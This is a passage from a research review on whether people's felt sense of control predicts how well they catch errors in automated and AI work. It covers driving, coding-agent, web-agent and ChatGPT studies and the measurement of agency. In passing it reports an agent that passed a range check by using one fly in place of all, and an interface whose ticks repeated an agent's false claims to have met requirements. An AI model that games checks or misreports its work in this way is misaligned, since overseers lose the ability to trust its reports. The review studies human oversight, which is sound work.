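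Drivers felt the same control over the car's speed with and without the automatic braking, with average ratings above 5 out of 7 in every condition. They also thought they had driven better with the braking (partial η² = 0.25), and they kept a steadier speed after it had ended. In an earlier study by the same group, steering assistance had lowered felt agency. Wen and colleagues conclude that assistance need not lower felt agency if it carries out what the driver already intends. The sample was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a drop as big as the earlier one (d = 0.60), but could easily have missed a smaller one.

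The car braked whether or not the driver pressed the pedal, so a slow reaction had few consequences and drivers might not have noticed their own delay. Nobody crashed, with or without the assistance. The study shows that drivers can credit themselves with a system's good work. Because the braking never failed, it couldn't show whether they would have caught the system's mistakes.

In *Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?*, Fu, Johns and colleagues (2020) report an experiment with 48 drivers whose emergency braking system either missed threats, worked perfectly or raised false alarms. Drivers whose system missed threats were more vigilant and coped better with a potentially fatal failure. According to Wen and colleagues, this system missed half of the potential collisions, yet its drivers completed the course without a crash. Many of the other drivers reacted too late to a danger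 their system had not detected, and crashed. Drivers also performed worse with more automation, whichever braking system they had.

Fu and colleagues' findings concern vigilance and driving performance rather than felt agency, so they don't show that the drivers with the unreliable brakes did better because they felt more in control. These drivers also had to brake for themselves more often and had less reason to trust the car, either of which could have kept them alert. If success raises felt agency in a car as it did in the dot task, the drivers whose brakes worked smoothly may have felt more in control until the failure.

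### When there is a fault to notice

Shared-control tasks rarely include a system failure for participants to catch. In the joystick task, the computer always had the correct position of the bar's centre, and in the dot task, it discarded only wrong turns.

Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2017), in *The influence of performance on action-effect integration in sense of agency*, did give people something like a fault to detect. They used the dot task again, but delayed the dot's response by between 0 and 480 milliseconds. After each trial, participants said whether the dot had responded late and then rated their agency. In the first experiment, which analysed data from 16 people, participants reported the 480-millisecond delay less often when the computer had helped them. The help made no reliable difference at shorter delays.

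False alarms did not reliably change, so the help seems to have lowered sensitivity rather than made the criterion stricter. In a second experiment without a target, the computer ignored 32% of key presses at random. Participants then reported more delays that did not exist, perhaps because the interference made them suspicious, but they were no better at detecting the longest real delays.

In the first experiment, participants tended to give lower agency ratings on trials where they reported a delay, even after the analysis controlled for the delay's actual length. In this rare direct comparison, high felt agency went with missed faults, the opposite of what the engagement account predicts.

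The readout account explains this at least as well as the reassurance account. Participants answered the question about delay just before they rated their agency, so noticing a delay could have lowered the rating, although the researchers had told them to treat the two as separate. Help also brought the dot to the square sooner, which left participants less time to notice the delay. Unlike a wrong figure in an AI-written report, a slow response to a key press interferes with what a person is doing.

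## Studies of people checking the work of AI systems

A person reviewing a finished report or program may get no signal that it contains a mistake. Several recent studies gave people AI work with such mistakes, recorded whether they caught them, and asked them to assess their own checking in terms of confidence, thoroughness or trust. A brief search for experiments from 2025 and 2026 found none that measured felt agency or perceived control alongside acceptance of wrong AI output in writing, coding, medicine or decision aids, though it could have missed some. The existing studies do show how well people's other impressions of their own oversight match what they catch.

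### Thirty-six programmers and a coding agent

Dissanayake and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence. Their 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. Participants had to ask an agent for the code, which it wrote straight into their file. They could then read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent. In each round, the agent's first attempt was correct in one task, had a silent defect in another and an obvious defect in the third. Code with the obvious defect failed automatic checks and a comment explained the problem, while code with the silent defect passed the same checks. Participants knew from the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

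In one task, the code had to merge overlapping classes booked in the same room. Because of a silent defect, it also merged classes that did not overlap, such as one ending at ten and another starting at ten. Only 1 of 12 participants caught this. In another task, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and 9 of 12 caught the defect. Overall, participants found and fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome.

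The researchers also traced how far participants got with each silent defect.

| What the participant did | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The largest drop was between the first two rows. In 23 tasks, participants made only general checks, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own code. In five others, they produced output that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant.

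This is a problem for the engagement account, according to which felt agency helps by making people try harder. Participants already made some voluntary effort in nearly every task, but many had no idea what might be wrong. Rerunning the same example five times doesn't bring someone closer to finding the defect. Extra effort would help only if they spent it on something like rereading the requirements and checking which ones the example left out.

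Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably came after detection, when participants had to fix the defect and test the repair. They also spent 62% of their time not typing when they caught the defect, compared with 43% when they missed it. This is consistent with careful reading, although they may have spent some of that time waiting for the agent to make repairs.

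Participants with more programming skill caught more silent defects, with a correlation of 0.34 between skill and detection. Intermediate programmers, the largest group, caught 39%, a rate between those of beginners and advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Less skilled participants were not correspondingly less confident, so they could not tell from their confidence that the code was beyond their ability to check.

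A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after an obvious one, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the researchers treat the result as suggestive. If it holds up, one correct result may be enough to make people less careful again.

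### Confidence and thoroughness

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the code met all the requirements and how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions.

Participants' confidence ratings were almost useless for identifying work with missed defects. Of the 43 silent defects that participants missed, 34 were in work they had given a confidence rating of 4 or 5, so rechecking only work rated 3 or lower would have covered just nine.

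Between the two rounds, participants saw the results of their first three solutions. They caught 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. Their average confidence on these tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09, so confidence ratings alone would not have shown the improvement. All participants received this feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice instead.

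Ratings of thoroughness were more informative. They averaged 4.14 when participants caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught it. Ten gave that task the higher rating and one gave it the lower. Participants also spent longer and ran the code more often on tasks where they felt more thorough than usual.

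However, people who generally gave themselves higher ratings did not spend longer or run the code more often than people who gave lower ones. The evidence supports only one of the three meanings of "predicts", the one that compares each person with themselves, so a manager could not use these ratings to find out who checks most carefully.

Thoroughness ratings predicted detection only weakly, with a correlation of 0.27. In a randomly chosen pair of one caught and one missed defect, the caught defect would have the higher rating about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

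Participants also gave the rating after finishing the task, so finding and repairing a defect may have led them to say that they had checked thoroughly. Such a rating could help an organisation decide which finished work to recheck, but the study does not show that feeling thorough leads people to find errors.

### How far the results apply to felt agency

Neither rating measures felt agency, which can differ from both. Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One described staying in control while deliberately paying less attention to tasks that did not deserve the effort, which may have been sensible.

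Felt agency could behave like either of the two ratings, depending on what people are asked. Confidence is a judgment about the result, which still looks good when a defect is silent. In the shared-control experiments, people felt more control when things turned out well. So a programmer asked a general question about control just after all the checks have passed will probably give a high rating whether or not a defect remains.

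A question about how much the programmer shaped the code's logic might work more like a measure of thoroughness, because it is about something they did. It would then be useful mainly as a substitute for a record of their behaviour. But the programming interface can already record which tests they ran and which lines they changed, and that record is harder to inflate than a rating.

The common-cause account holds only if skilled people feel more agency as well as catch more errors. The results on skill complicate this account because skilled participants were not correspondingly more confident, and it is unknown whether they felt more in control.

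Researchers could find out by asking participants about control before they test the code. That study would have to be larger, because the within-person comparison can use only people who catch one defect and miss another. It would need about 50 such people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, which means recruiting about 110 programmers if they caught defects at the same rate as the programmers in this study. Dissanayake and colleagues' analysis of detection also covers only the defects, so it cannot separate sensitivity from criterion.

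### A clearer record of the agent's work

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, to test whether better access to what an agent did helps people check its work. The agent, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks on the web.

Participants in the first study had a good deal of actual control. They could edit the agent's plan, take over its browser at any time and approve or refuse important actions. Yet 16 of the 31 attempts they completed ended with a wrong result. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts failed, most often because the agent could not find a child's ticket price and estimated it. Three of the six people this happened to noticed, but none of the three found the right answer. The study had no comparison group with less control, so it cannot show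 whether control helped, but it does show that people can fail to notice an error they have the power to correct.

The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

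Participants often said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked reasonable, and one wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. If the comparator model extends to this kind of work, a match between the agent's steps and a person's own plan should also raise felt agency. But such a match is weak evidence that the agent carried out each step correctly.

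For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the list of requirements and assumptions. A green tick, yellow question mark or red cross showed whether the agent had met each requirement, and participants could click to see the evidence. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with a version of the original interface, and half the answers in each set were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the averages the researchers report.

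| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, a difference of only two judgements out of 48, because participants rejected two fewer correct answers. They caught the same number of errors as before. They did so faster, but with so few participants the true effect on speed could be zero.

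The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original interface, participants were much less sure about the wrong answers they accepted than about the right ones. With the new interface, they were about equally sure of both, so low confidence was no longer a sign of a missed error. This finding is based on 11 missed errors with each interface, and the 95% confidence interval for the increase in confidence runs from almost nothing (0.01 standard deviations) to a very large effect (1.88).

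Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed. The ticks were based on the agent's own account of its work, so participants saw a tick even when the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement. Even if confidence is used as a proxy for felt agency, the result only partly fits the reassurance account, because participants were more reassured but did not catch fewer errors.

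### Estimating one's own score

*Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on whether AI makes people worse at judging their own performance. Only the second includes a group that worked without AI, which is needed to answer that question. Participants answered 20 logical reasoning problems from the US Law School Admission Test, rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, and then estimated how many they had got right. Those with AI had to consult ChatGPT at least once per problem.

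In the first experiment, 246 people using ChatGPT scored 13.0 on average and thought they had scored 16.5. The comparison group, who had taken the same test without AI in an earlier study, averaged 9.5. The second experiment had 452 participants, with and without AI, and offered them money for estimating their scores accurately.

| Second experiment | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score (of 20) | 13.3 | 9.7 |
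| Estimated score | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Confidence in right answers | 86 | 78 |
| Confidence in wrong answers | 83 | 73 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The last row gives the probability that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong answer of their own. A value of 0.5 would mean that confidence carried no information. The value was 0.62, which made confidence about as weak a signal as the programmers' ratings of thoroughness.

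In the second experiment, people without AI overestimated their scores by as much as people with it, and their confidence was just as poor a guide to which answers were right. This result does not support public accounts of the research, which mostly attribute the overestimation to AI. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* does so in its title, and Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, writes that AI assistance seemed to create an illusion of competence.

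ChatGPT raised both performance and confidence. People who used it were more confident in their wrong answers than unaided people were in their right ones. Among unaided people, weaker performers misjudged themselves far more than stronger ones did, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. The study's statistical model did not clearly show this effect among people who used ChatGPT.

People's estimates of their own scores would be of modest value to an employer deciding which reviewers to rely on. Among ChatGPT users in the second experiment, those who thought they had done better had done slightly better (a correlation of 0.34). People who said they understood AI technology well overestimated their scores a little more than others did (a correlation of about 0.2 in both experiments). Together with the programmers' results, this suggests that an overseer needs to know the subject of the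 work, and that familiarity with AI is a poor substitute for that knowledge.

In the first experiment, the researchers also sorted participants by how they described using ChatGPT. About 59% relied on it heavily, often pasting in the question and taking the answer. Another 22% worked out their own answers and used ChatGPT to verify them, which the researchers describe as keeping control of the process. They conclude that how people used ChatGPT had no apparent effect on their scores or on how accurately they judged themselves. This conclusion is uncertain because the published group averages do not combine to give the average for the whole sample. The researchers also decided who had kept control without asking participants how much control they felt.

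A participant's test score only partly measures oversight, because it does not distinguish recognising ChatGPT's wrong answers from accepting its right ones. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65, slightly more than the people who used it in either experiment.

### Checking results in a biology laboratory

For the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, observed a computational biology laboratory where scientists were testing how well AI agents perform ordinary research tasks. Unlike experimenters, who plant the errors in their studies, these scientists did not know where the errors were.

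One task used video of fruit flies filmed while a small light went on and off. The agent had to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average the results across the group. Its figures fell within the range the scientists had set as correct. When the team reviewed its method, they found that it had used one fly to represent all the others, and that this fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed.

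Cases like this make it harder to define an error. A scientist who approved the agent's figures would have judged correctly if only the output counts, but the same procedure would give a wrong answer if the chosen fly were unusual. An experiment that scores only outputs would miss this kind of oversight failure.

Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. Ryo, the lead researcher, knew how flies walk, so he could make a precise prediction: the left and right legs should alternate. He plotted their movements, and if they did not alternate, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

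It did not protect against another kind of error Ryo described, caused by moving data between two programming languages, one of which counts from zero and the other from one. Every label then shifts by one video frame, but the code still runs, the legs still appear to alternate, and the plot looks plausible.

The scientists in the first case had considerable control over the test, since they had designed the task and set the range of acceptable answers. They discovered the shortcut by reading how the agent had done the work. This kind of reading can take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

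Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight requires knowledge of the system, observation of what it does, control over it and timely intervention. In the agent systems they studied, builders concentrate on intervention and sometimes control, and give less attention to knowledge and observation. For example, when OpenAI announced an agent in 2025, it told users that "you're always in control" because they could interrupt the agent or take over. If Passi and Singh are right, current products have more features that could make users feel in control than features that would help them find errors.

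The fieldwork did not measure whether anyone felt in control, and a team whose job is to test agents probably looks harder for faults than most users would. It is useful for showing what people may have to notice in real work, and how little they can learn from a result that looks correct.

### Trust and the acceptance of wrong answers

Research on trust comes closer to directly linking users' feelings to the errors they accept. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that users accepted more wrong AI advice when their trust was high, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.78 across the experimental settings. They also rejected correct advice less often, with correlations between −0.74 and −0.90. These correlations are so strong partly because the researchers combined the answers of all users in each setting, which removes much of the variation between individuals.

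Users who trusted the system more objected less often to both good and bad advice. In signal detection terms, trust seems mainly to have shifted the criterion, or users' threshold for objecting. Trust therefore predicted which kind of mistake people made, but these correlations alone do not show whether it affected their ability to tell good advice from bad.

Felt agency might also move the criterion, but the direction is unclear. Someone who feels in charge may be more willing to overrule the AI, or may regard its answer as their own and defend it.

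People sometimes follow an AI system's advice even when they consider it unreliable. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants learned whether the advice they had received was right. They generally rated helpful assistants as more reliable than unhelpful ones, and they rated an assistant that gave false advice at only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability. They still followed that assistant's advice on 61% of the final trials, though some may have reached the same wrong answers without it.

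*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which users rated conversations favourably even though the AI had left their beliefs or actions less in line with reality.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compares prompts meant to make people think before accepting an AI's plan and draft for a piece of writing. People given "what if" prompts missed errors most often, and those given prompts about assumptions missed them least often. The difference was reliable but small (Cramér's V = 0.19). The researchers also examined trust and how much critical thinking people believed they had done. They recorded needless objections as well as missed errors, so a similar experiment that also asked people how much control they felt would be a fairly good test of whether felt agency is related to error detection.

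Some studies measure agency but not error detection. In the first two experiments by Didion and colleagues, participants' time estimates suggested less agency over later events than over the first, but the researchers did not test whether participants could catch an error by the computer. If felt agency fades this quickly in a chain of three events, people may feel little agency over the result of an AI agent's fifty steps, whether the result is right or wrong. According to *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), people who increasingly defer to AI may come to feel less ownership of their judgements and actions, but these effects are still unclear.

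## Measurement research on whether agency scores could forecast anything

Even if felt agency affects error detection, agency scores could be useless for predicting it if they measure the feeling badly. The feeling is hard to measure because, as Moore points out, people are only faintly aware of it while they act. The two main measures, ratings and intentional binding, often disagree, so a forecast of oversight quality could depend on which one a researcher chose.

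### Ratings and binding

In *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?*, Dewey and Knoblich (2014) tested whether people who score high on one measure of agency also score high on others. Seventy-eight people pressed a key, heard a tone 200, 400 or 1,200 milliseconds later, and held down the space bar for as long as they thought the interval had lasted. As a baseline, they did the same for pairs of tones played by the computer. After each block of key presses, they rated from 1 to 9 how confident they were that they had produced the tones.

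As expected, people judged the intervals after their own key presses to be shorter, an effect called binding. But the strength of binding was hardly related to their ratings in the same task, with correlations of 0.08 to 0.17, none statistically reliable. Binding was also not reliably related to another implicit measure, people's tendency to hear tones they triggered themselves as quieter. Scores on a questionnaire about control over life in general did not correlate with any of the task measures.

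Dewey and Knoblich caution that participants may have answered the question without drawing on whatever process produces binding, because it was obvious who had caused the tones. The sample was also too small to rule out a modest relation. The observed correlation was 0.17, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.05 to 0.38. Even a correlation of 0.38 would be too low for binding to stand in for a rating.

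Veillette, Ho and Nusbaum (2024), in *Metacognition bridges experiences and beliefs in sense of agency*, tested a larger sample of 195 participants. They measured binding with the rotating clock and gave participants the Sense of Agency Scale, a 13-item questionnaire about how much control people generally believe they have. Correlations between binding and questionnaire scores ranged from −0.06 to 0.08. *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* (2024) likewise found no relation between binding and this questionnaire, in patients or in healthy participants.

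All these results compare one person with another. Binding and agency ratings might still rise and fall together within each person, as they did when Berberian and colleagues increased automation. Other evidence for this is mixed. In *Revisiting the link between body and agency* (2018), binding was stronger when a virtual hand moved as participants did, but those whose binding changed most did not show a larger change in their agency ratings. In *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* (2026), which tested 31 people in virtual reality, binding and ratings agreed in only one of six comparisons, for active movements whose effect followed after 200 milliseconds. An overseer usually waits far longer than that to see the effect of a decision.

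### An artificial partner

Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*, found that the two measures can move in opposite directions. They adapted Beyer and colleagues' balloon task, replacing the balloon with a growing circle. As in the original, waiting saved points but risked the largest loss, which came if the circle turned red before anyone stopped it. Participants worked either alone or with a smiling-faced program called "Bobby", which could also stop the circle. In both conditions, participants could press the key whenever they liked, so their own ability to act did not change.

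A tone sounded when the circle stopped, and the circle changed colour about a second later. Participants reproduced this interval and then rated how much control they felt over the outcome. The results cover only trials in which they had stopped the circle themselves.

| | Alone | With Bobby |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (123 people): control rating (1 to 100) | 68.7 | 63.5 |
| Experiment 1: reproduced interval as a share of the real one | 0.98 | 0.91 |
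| Experiment 2 (102 people): control rating (1 to 100) | 71.6 | 62.0 |
| Experiment 2: reproduced interval as a share of the real one | 0.89 | 0.84 |

A smaller share means stronger binding, so participants felt less agency with Bobby according to their ratings but more according to binding. The evidence for the change in binding is much weaker than the evidence for the change in ratings. Across both experiments, the data were about three times as likely if Bobby changed binding as if he did not, compared with more than a thousand times for the ratings. Le and colleagues argue that binding grew stronger only because Bobby could act, but in the second experiment it did not differ reliably between blocks in which he could act and blocks in which he only watched.

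They explain the disagreement by saying that ratings reflect how people consciously assign responsibility, while binding reflects how strongly the mind links an action to its effect. Participants chose to do the job themselves when they could have left it to Bobby, which may have strengthened that link. If this is right, both measures may be working properly and still lead to opposite forecasts. On the engagement account, someone relying on ratings would expect people to be less attentive alongside an AI partner, while someone relying on binding would expect them to be more attentive.

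The experiments also provide a rough test of whether control ratings or binding predict timely action. Participants working alone let the circle turn red in about 17% of trials. Neither measure was reliably related to how often each person acted. But waiting saved points, so many of these misses were probably failed gambles rather than lapses of attention.

### The dispute over intentional binding

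Psychologists adopted binding as a measure of agency because it seemed to require a voluntary action. Several groups, including Kirsch and colleagues (2019), also found binding, though weaker, when a device moved the participant. Critics conclude that binding comes from seeing one event as the cause of another. That would make it a poor measure of agency, since people also see causal links between events they had no part in.

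Kong and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding*, asked participants to estimate the time from a voluntary movement, a passive movement or an outside signal to a sight or sound. They made the three starting events about equally predictable. Estimates were no shorter after voluntary movements than after passive ones, which contradicts the classic finding, but they were shorter after both kinds of movement than after the outside signal. Kong and colleagues attribute this difference to how the brain combines sensations and predicts timing. If they are right, the usual comparison between key presses and computer tones doesn't isolate intention.

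*Intentional Binding: Merely a Procedural Confound?* (Gutzeit and colleagues, 2023) raises the related concern that moving the body can itself alter the perception of time, so an experiment that compares pressing a key with sitting still may produce binding for that reason alone.

Defenders of the measure cite experiments in which a magnetic pulse to the brain made a participant's finger twitch. The twitch and the tone after it seemed further apart in time, the reverse of binding, but hardly any other kind of involuntary movement has produced this effect. Defenders also argue that better control conditions would solve the problem. Borhani, Beck and Haggard (*Choosing, Doing, and Controlling*, 2017) separately varied whether participants chose the outcome and whether they made the movement themselves. Le and colleagues cite this work as evidence that a suitable comparison can reveal the part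 of binding that comes from intention. They also cite Scott and colleagues (2022), who accept binding as a marker of agency in voluntary action if the causal relation between the events is held constant.

This defence may justify using binding to compare two carefully matched conditions, but not to predict how well a particular overseer will do, because that person's score depends on how they perceive causes, sensations and time as well as on their sense of agency.

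*Diverging implicit measurement of sense of agency* (Siebertz and Jansen, 2022) measured binding in the same people with the rotating clock and with direct estimates of the interval. In samples of 46 and 36 people, the evidence moderately favoured no correlation between the two methods. Each method gave consistent scores, so random error is an unlikely explanation. The two methods seem to measure different things, and could rank the same overseers differently.

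### What else a control rating reflects

Ratings at least concern the right experience, but other factors also influence them. *Artificial vibrotactile feedback elicits neural correlates of sense of agency* (2026) lists alertness and task demands among these factors. This could make a rating useful for forecasting, as an indirect measure of how tired someone is.

Ratings of control can also reflect how much people like using a device. *Sense of Agency and User Experience* (Bergström, Knibbe and colleagues, 2022) compared a button, a touchpad and touching one's own skin as ways to control a computer. An implicit measure indicated more agency with skin input. In a simple game, people reported more control with skin input than with the touchpad, but not more than with the button, which gave better performance. The paper concludes that other parts of the user experience can affect people's ratings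 more than differences in their basic sense of control do. A pleasant and responsive review tool might therefore earn high control ratings from people who have little influence over the AI's work.

The review *The Interplay Between Affective Processing and Sense of Agency During Action Regulation* mentions two further problems. Participants may give the answer they think the experimenter wants, and knowing the outcome may change how they remember feeling.

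### Reading, approving and rejecting

Measuring binding requires an action at a definite moment, an effect soon afterwards and many repetitions. Veillette and colleagues, for example, collected 40 trials in each of four conditions. A person reviewing an AI-written report may read for ten minutes without doing anything an experimenter could time. The effects of approving it may appear days later, and rejecting it may mainly mean that nothing happens. An experimenter could make the "approve" button play a tone, but the binding would then be between the click and the tone, which the reviewer controls completely whatever the report contains.

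A person's sense of agency over a movement may be a poor predictor of their sense of agency over its immediate result. In *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency*, Charalampaki, Maurer and colleagues (2025) had 40 people play a partly virtual ball-throwing game. They altered what participants saw of either their own movement or the ball's flight. Participants said which of two throws they had controlled more, then rated their confidence. How well a person's confidence tracked their accuracy about movements was unrelated to how well it tracked their accuracy about the ball's flight. This analysis was exploratory, and the sample was small for a correlation. Still, a click is connected much less directly to the contents of a report than an arm movement is to a ball's flight.

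Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, proposes that researchers measure agency at the point of decision, in addition to agency over movements (action-level) and over their effects in the world (outcome-level). Decision-level agency is the experience of originating a decision and committing to it, which can occur without any movement. It includes decisions to hold back, so it could cover a reviewer who reads a change and decides not to approve it. Kong distinguishes it from confidence in the decision and from a judgement made after the outcome.

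Measuring decision-level agency separately would distinguish a reviewer who reads the code, forms an opinion and approves it from one who approves it because an AI-written summary recommended doing so. Both fully control the click and cause the code to go live, but only the first would be expected to feel that the verdict was their own. Kong predicts that AI suggestions will lower ratings of decision-level agency and leave outcome-level measures unchanged, and proposes to test this by comparing choices people make unaided with choices they adopt after an AI agent has strongly suggested them.

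Kong does not say whether decision-level agency would predict error detection. People who feel that a verdict came from the AI are plausibly more likely to have accepted its mistakes, but a reviewer may also adopt the AI's recommendation after checking it thoroughly. A greater problem is that people may not notice the AI's influence. If an AI's summary leaves out the one requirement that the code fails, the reviewer may still feel that approving the code was their own decision. The rating would then miss the cases that matter most, just as felt agency at the outcome level misses silent errors.

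There is not yet an established way to measure the sense of agency over decisions made without movement. Kong describes the design for this as still to be developed. The most relevant evidence is an experiment by Lopez-Sola and colleagues (2021), in which people who believed a particular thought had triggered a sound reported about as much agency as people who believed a movement had.

Research on technology meant to support thinking has similar measurement problems. Villa, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Whose mind is it anyway?*, searched two databases for work published from 2003 to 2023 and screened 434 papers. Only 27 examined agency in cognitive augmentation (technology that extends abilities such as memory and decision-making) or closely related fields. They found a lack of objective measures and noted that researchers usually give questionnaires, interviews and binding tasks at fixed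 points, often after people have finished using the technology, and so miss changes during the task.

Villa and colleagues propose brain recordings as a continuous measure of the sense of agency. They analysed EEG data from 27 people who played a card game about risk with and without what they believed was help from an AI. The strength of two brain rhythms, alpha and low beta, differed between the conditions. But people who think they have help may also expect to do better, try less hard or worry less, and any of these could change the recording. Charalampaki and colleagues note that some earlier studies link more agency to stronger alpha activity and others to weaker. Until researchers resolve this conflict, they cannot tell from a supervisor's alpha rhythm whether the supervisor feels in control.

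### How noisy scores hide a real link

Random error makes a real relation look weaker than it is. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between people, with the rest due to chance. On average, a study will observe

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the agency score × reliability of the detection score)

If felt agency and error detection truly correlate at 0.40, and their scores have reliabilities of 0.50 and 0.60, a study will find a correlation of about 0.40 × √0.30, or 0.22. The study would need about 160 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting this correlation. With perfectly reliable measures, it would need about 47.

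The assumed reliability of 0.50 is lower than that of the Sense of Agency Scale. Veillette and colleagues put the internal consistency of its positive items at 0.65 and of its negative items at 0.84, and cite correlations of 0.78 and 0.74 between scores taken two months apart. But that scale measures lasting beliefs, and a rating of control over one task is probably less stable. In Dewey and Knoblich's experiment, people's ratings in two similar tasks on the same day correlated at only 0.33, although the delays before the tones also differed between the tasks.

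The reliability of the detection score depends heavily on how many errors each person has a chance to catch. Suppose people catch half of all silent errors on average, and their true catch rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A test with two silent errors per person, as in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, would have a reliability of about 0.28. Eight errors would raise it to 0.60, and twenty to 0.79. With only two errors, the true correlation of 0.40 would appear as about 0.15, and the study would need roughly 350 people.

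The next table shows how likely studies of various sizes would be to detect a true correlation of 0.40. None of these studies tested this relation, so the figures only illustrate what their sample sizes would allow.

| Sample | People | Chance with perfect measures | Chance with reliabilities of 0.50 and 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berberian and colleagues, four levels of autopilot | 13 | 27% | 11% |
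| Gouraud and colleagues, unreliable autopilot | 16 | 33% | 13% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, coding agent | 36 | 68% | 25% |
| Dewey and Knoblich, key presses and tones | 78 | 96% | 49% |
| Le and colleagues, first experiment | 123 | over 99% | 68% |
| Veillette and colleagues, online tasks | 195 | over 99% | 87% |

Only the largest sample would be large enough for the noisier measures, and its participants were not overseeing anything. Small studies also overestimate the correlations they find. With 36 people, a correlation must reach about 0.33 to be statistically significant, so any significant result would be at least 1.5 times the expected average of 0.22.

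If one control rating has a reliability of 0.50, averaging four comparable ratings raises the reliability to 0.80 and reduces the required sample from 160 to about 100. But repetition and larger samples reduce only random error, so they can't turn a measure of time perception or satisfaction into a measure of felt agency.

A real correlation may still be of little use for choosing people. Suppose a manager compares two overseers using an agency score with a reliability of 0.50, and the true correlation between agency and error detection is again 0.40. The overseer with the higher score would be the better error detector about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A perfectly reliable score would raise this only to 63%.

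### What a valid test needs

A convincing test would have people review AI work that contains planted silent errors and enough correct items to estimate each person's sensitivity and criterion. About eight errors among 24 items might be a reasonable start, though errors this frequent would make the task a poor test of vigilance.

Participants should rate their control before they open each item and before anyone tells them whether it is wrong. This avoids the weakness of the programmers' thoroughness ratings, which came after the task. Finding an error in the fifth item may still lower the rating for the sixth, so the analysis should account for what each person has already found. Asking about control may also remind people to be careful, so some participants should review the same work without rating their control.

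The researchers would also have to vary actual control separately from felt control. They could let half the participants edit the code and run it on their own examples. Within each half, some participants would choose between two AI agents that are secretly identical, while others would be assigned one. Choosing may well raise both felt control and trust in the agent, so better detection among the choosers would suggest that the feeling of control itself helps, provided that their control ratings rose and their trust did not.

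Experimenters can also vary how much control participants actually have. In one of Veillette and colleagues' tasks, two dots moved on a screen, and participants had to identify the one that their mouse movements partly controlled. The computer adjusted the percentage of control. An oversight study could apply a set percentage of each reviewer's corrections and ask reviewers how much influence they thought they had. This would measure both the strength and the accuracy of their felt control.

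An agency score is worth collecting only if it also improves on predictions from information that is easier to obtain or better understood, such as skill, workload, trust and time on task. Suppose skill correlates with detection at 0.34, as it did among the programmers, agency correlates with detection at 0.22, and the two correlate with each other at 0.50. Skill alone accounts for 11.6% of the variance in detection, and adding agency raises this to 11.9%. A study would need about 2,100 people to detect such a small gain reliably, and an employer would do better to spend the money on a longer skills test.

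Poor measures of other factors can make an agency rating appear to add information of its own. For example, if a short skills test captures only part of someone's ability, the agency rating may pick up some of the rest. Researchers therefore need a good skills test, and they should check the forecast on people whose data they did not use to build it.

Time on task can mean the time since the session began or the time a person spends checking an item. Time since the session began is a sign of fatigue, so the analysis should adjust for it. If the engagement account is right, checking time may be how felt agency helps people detect errors, and adjusting for it would then remove the effect being studied. The researchers should report the results with and without adjusting for checking time. If agency predicts detection only without that adjustment, a record of checking time could replace the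 agency rating.

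## Proposals to use felt agency as a design target for oversight

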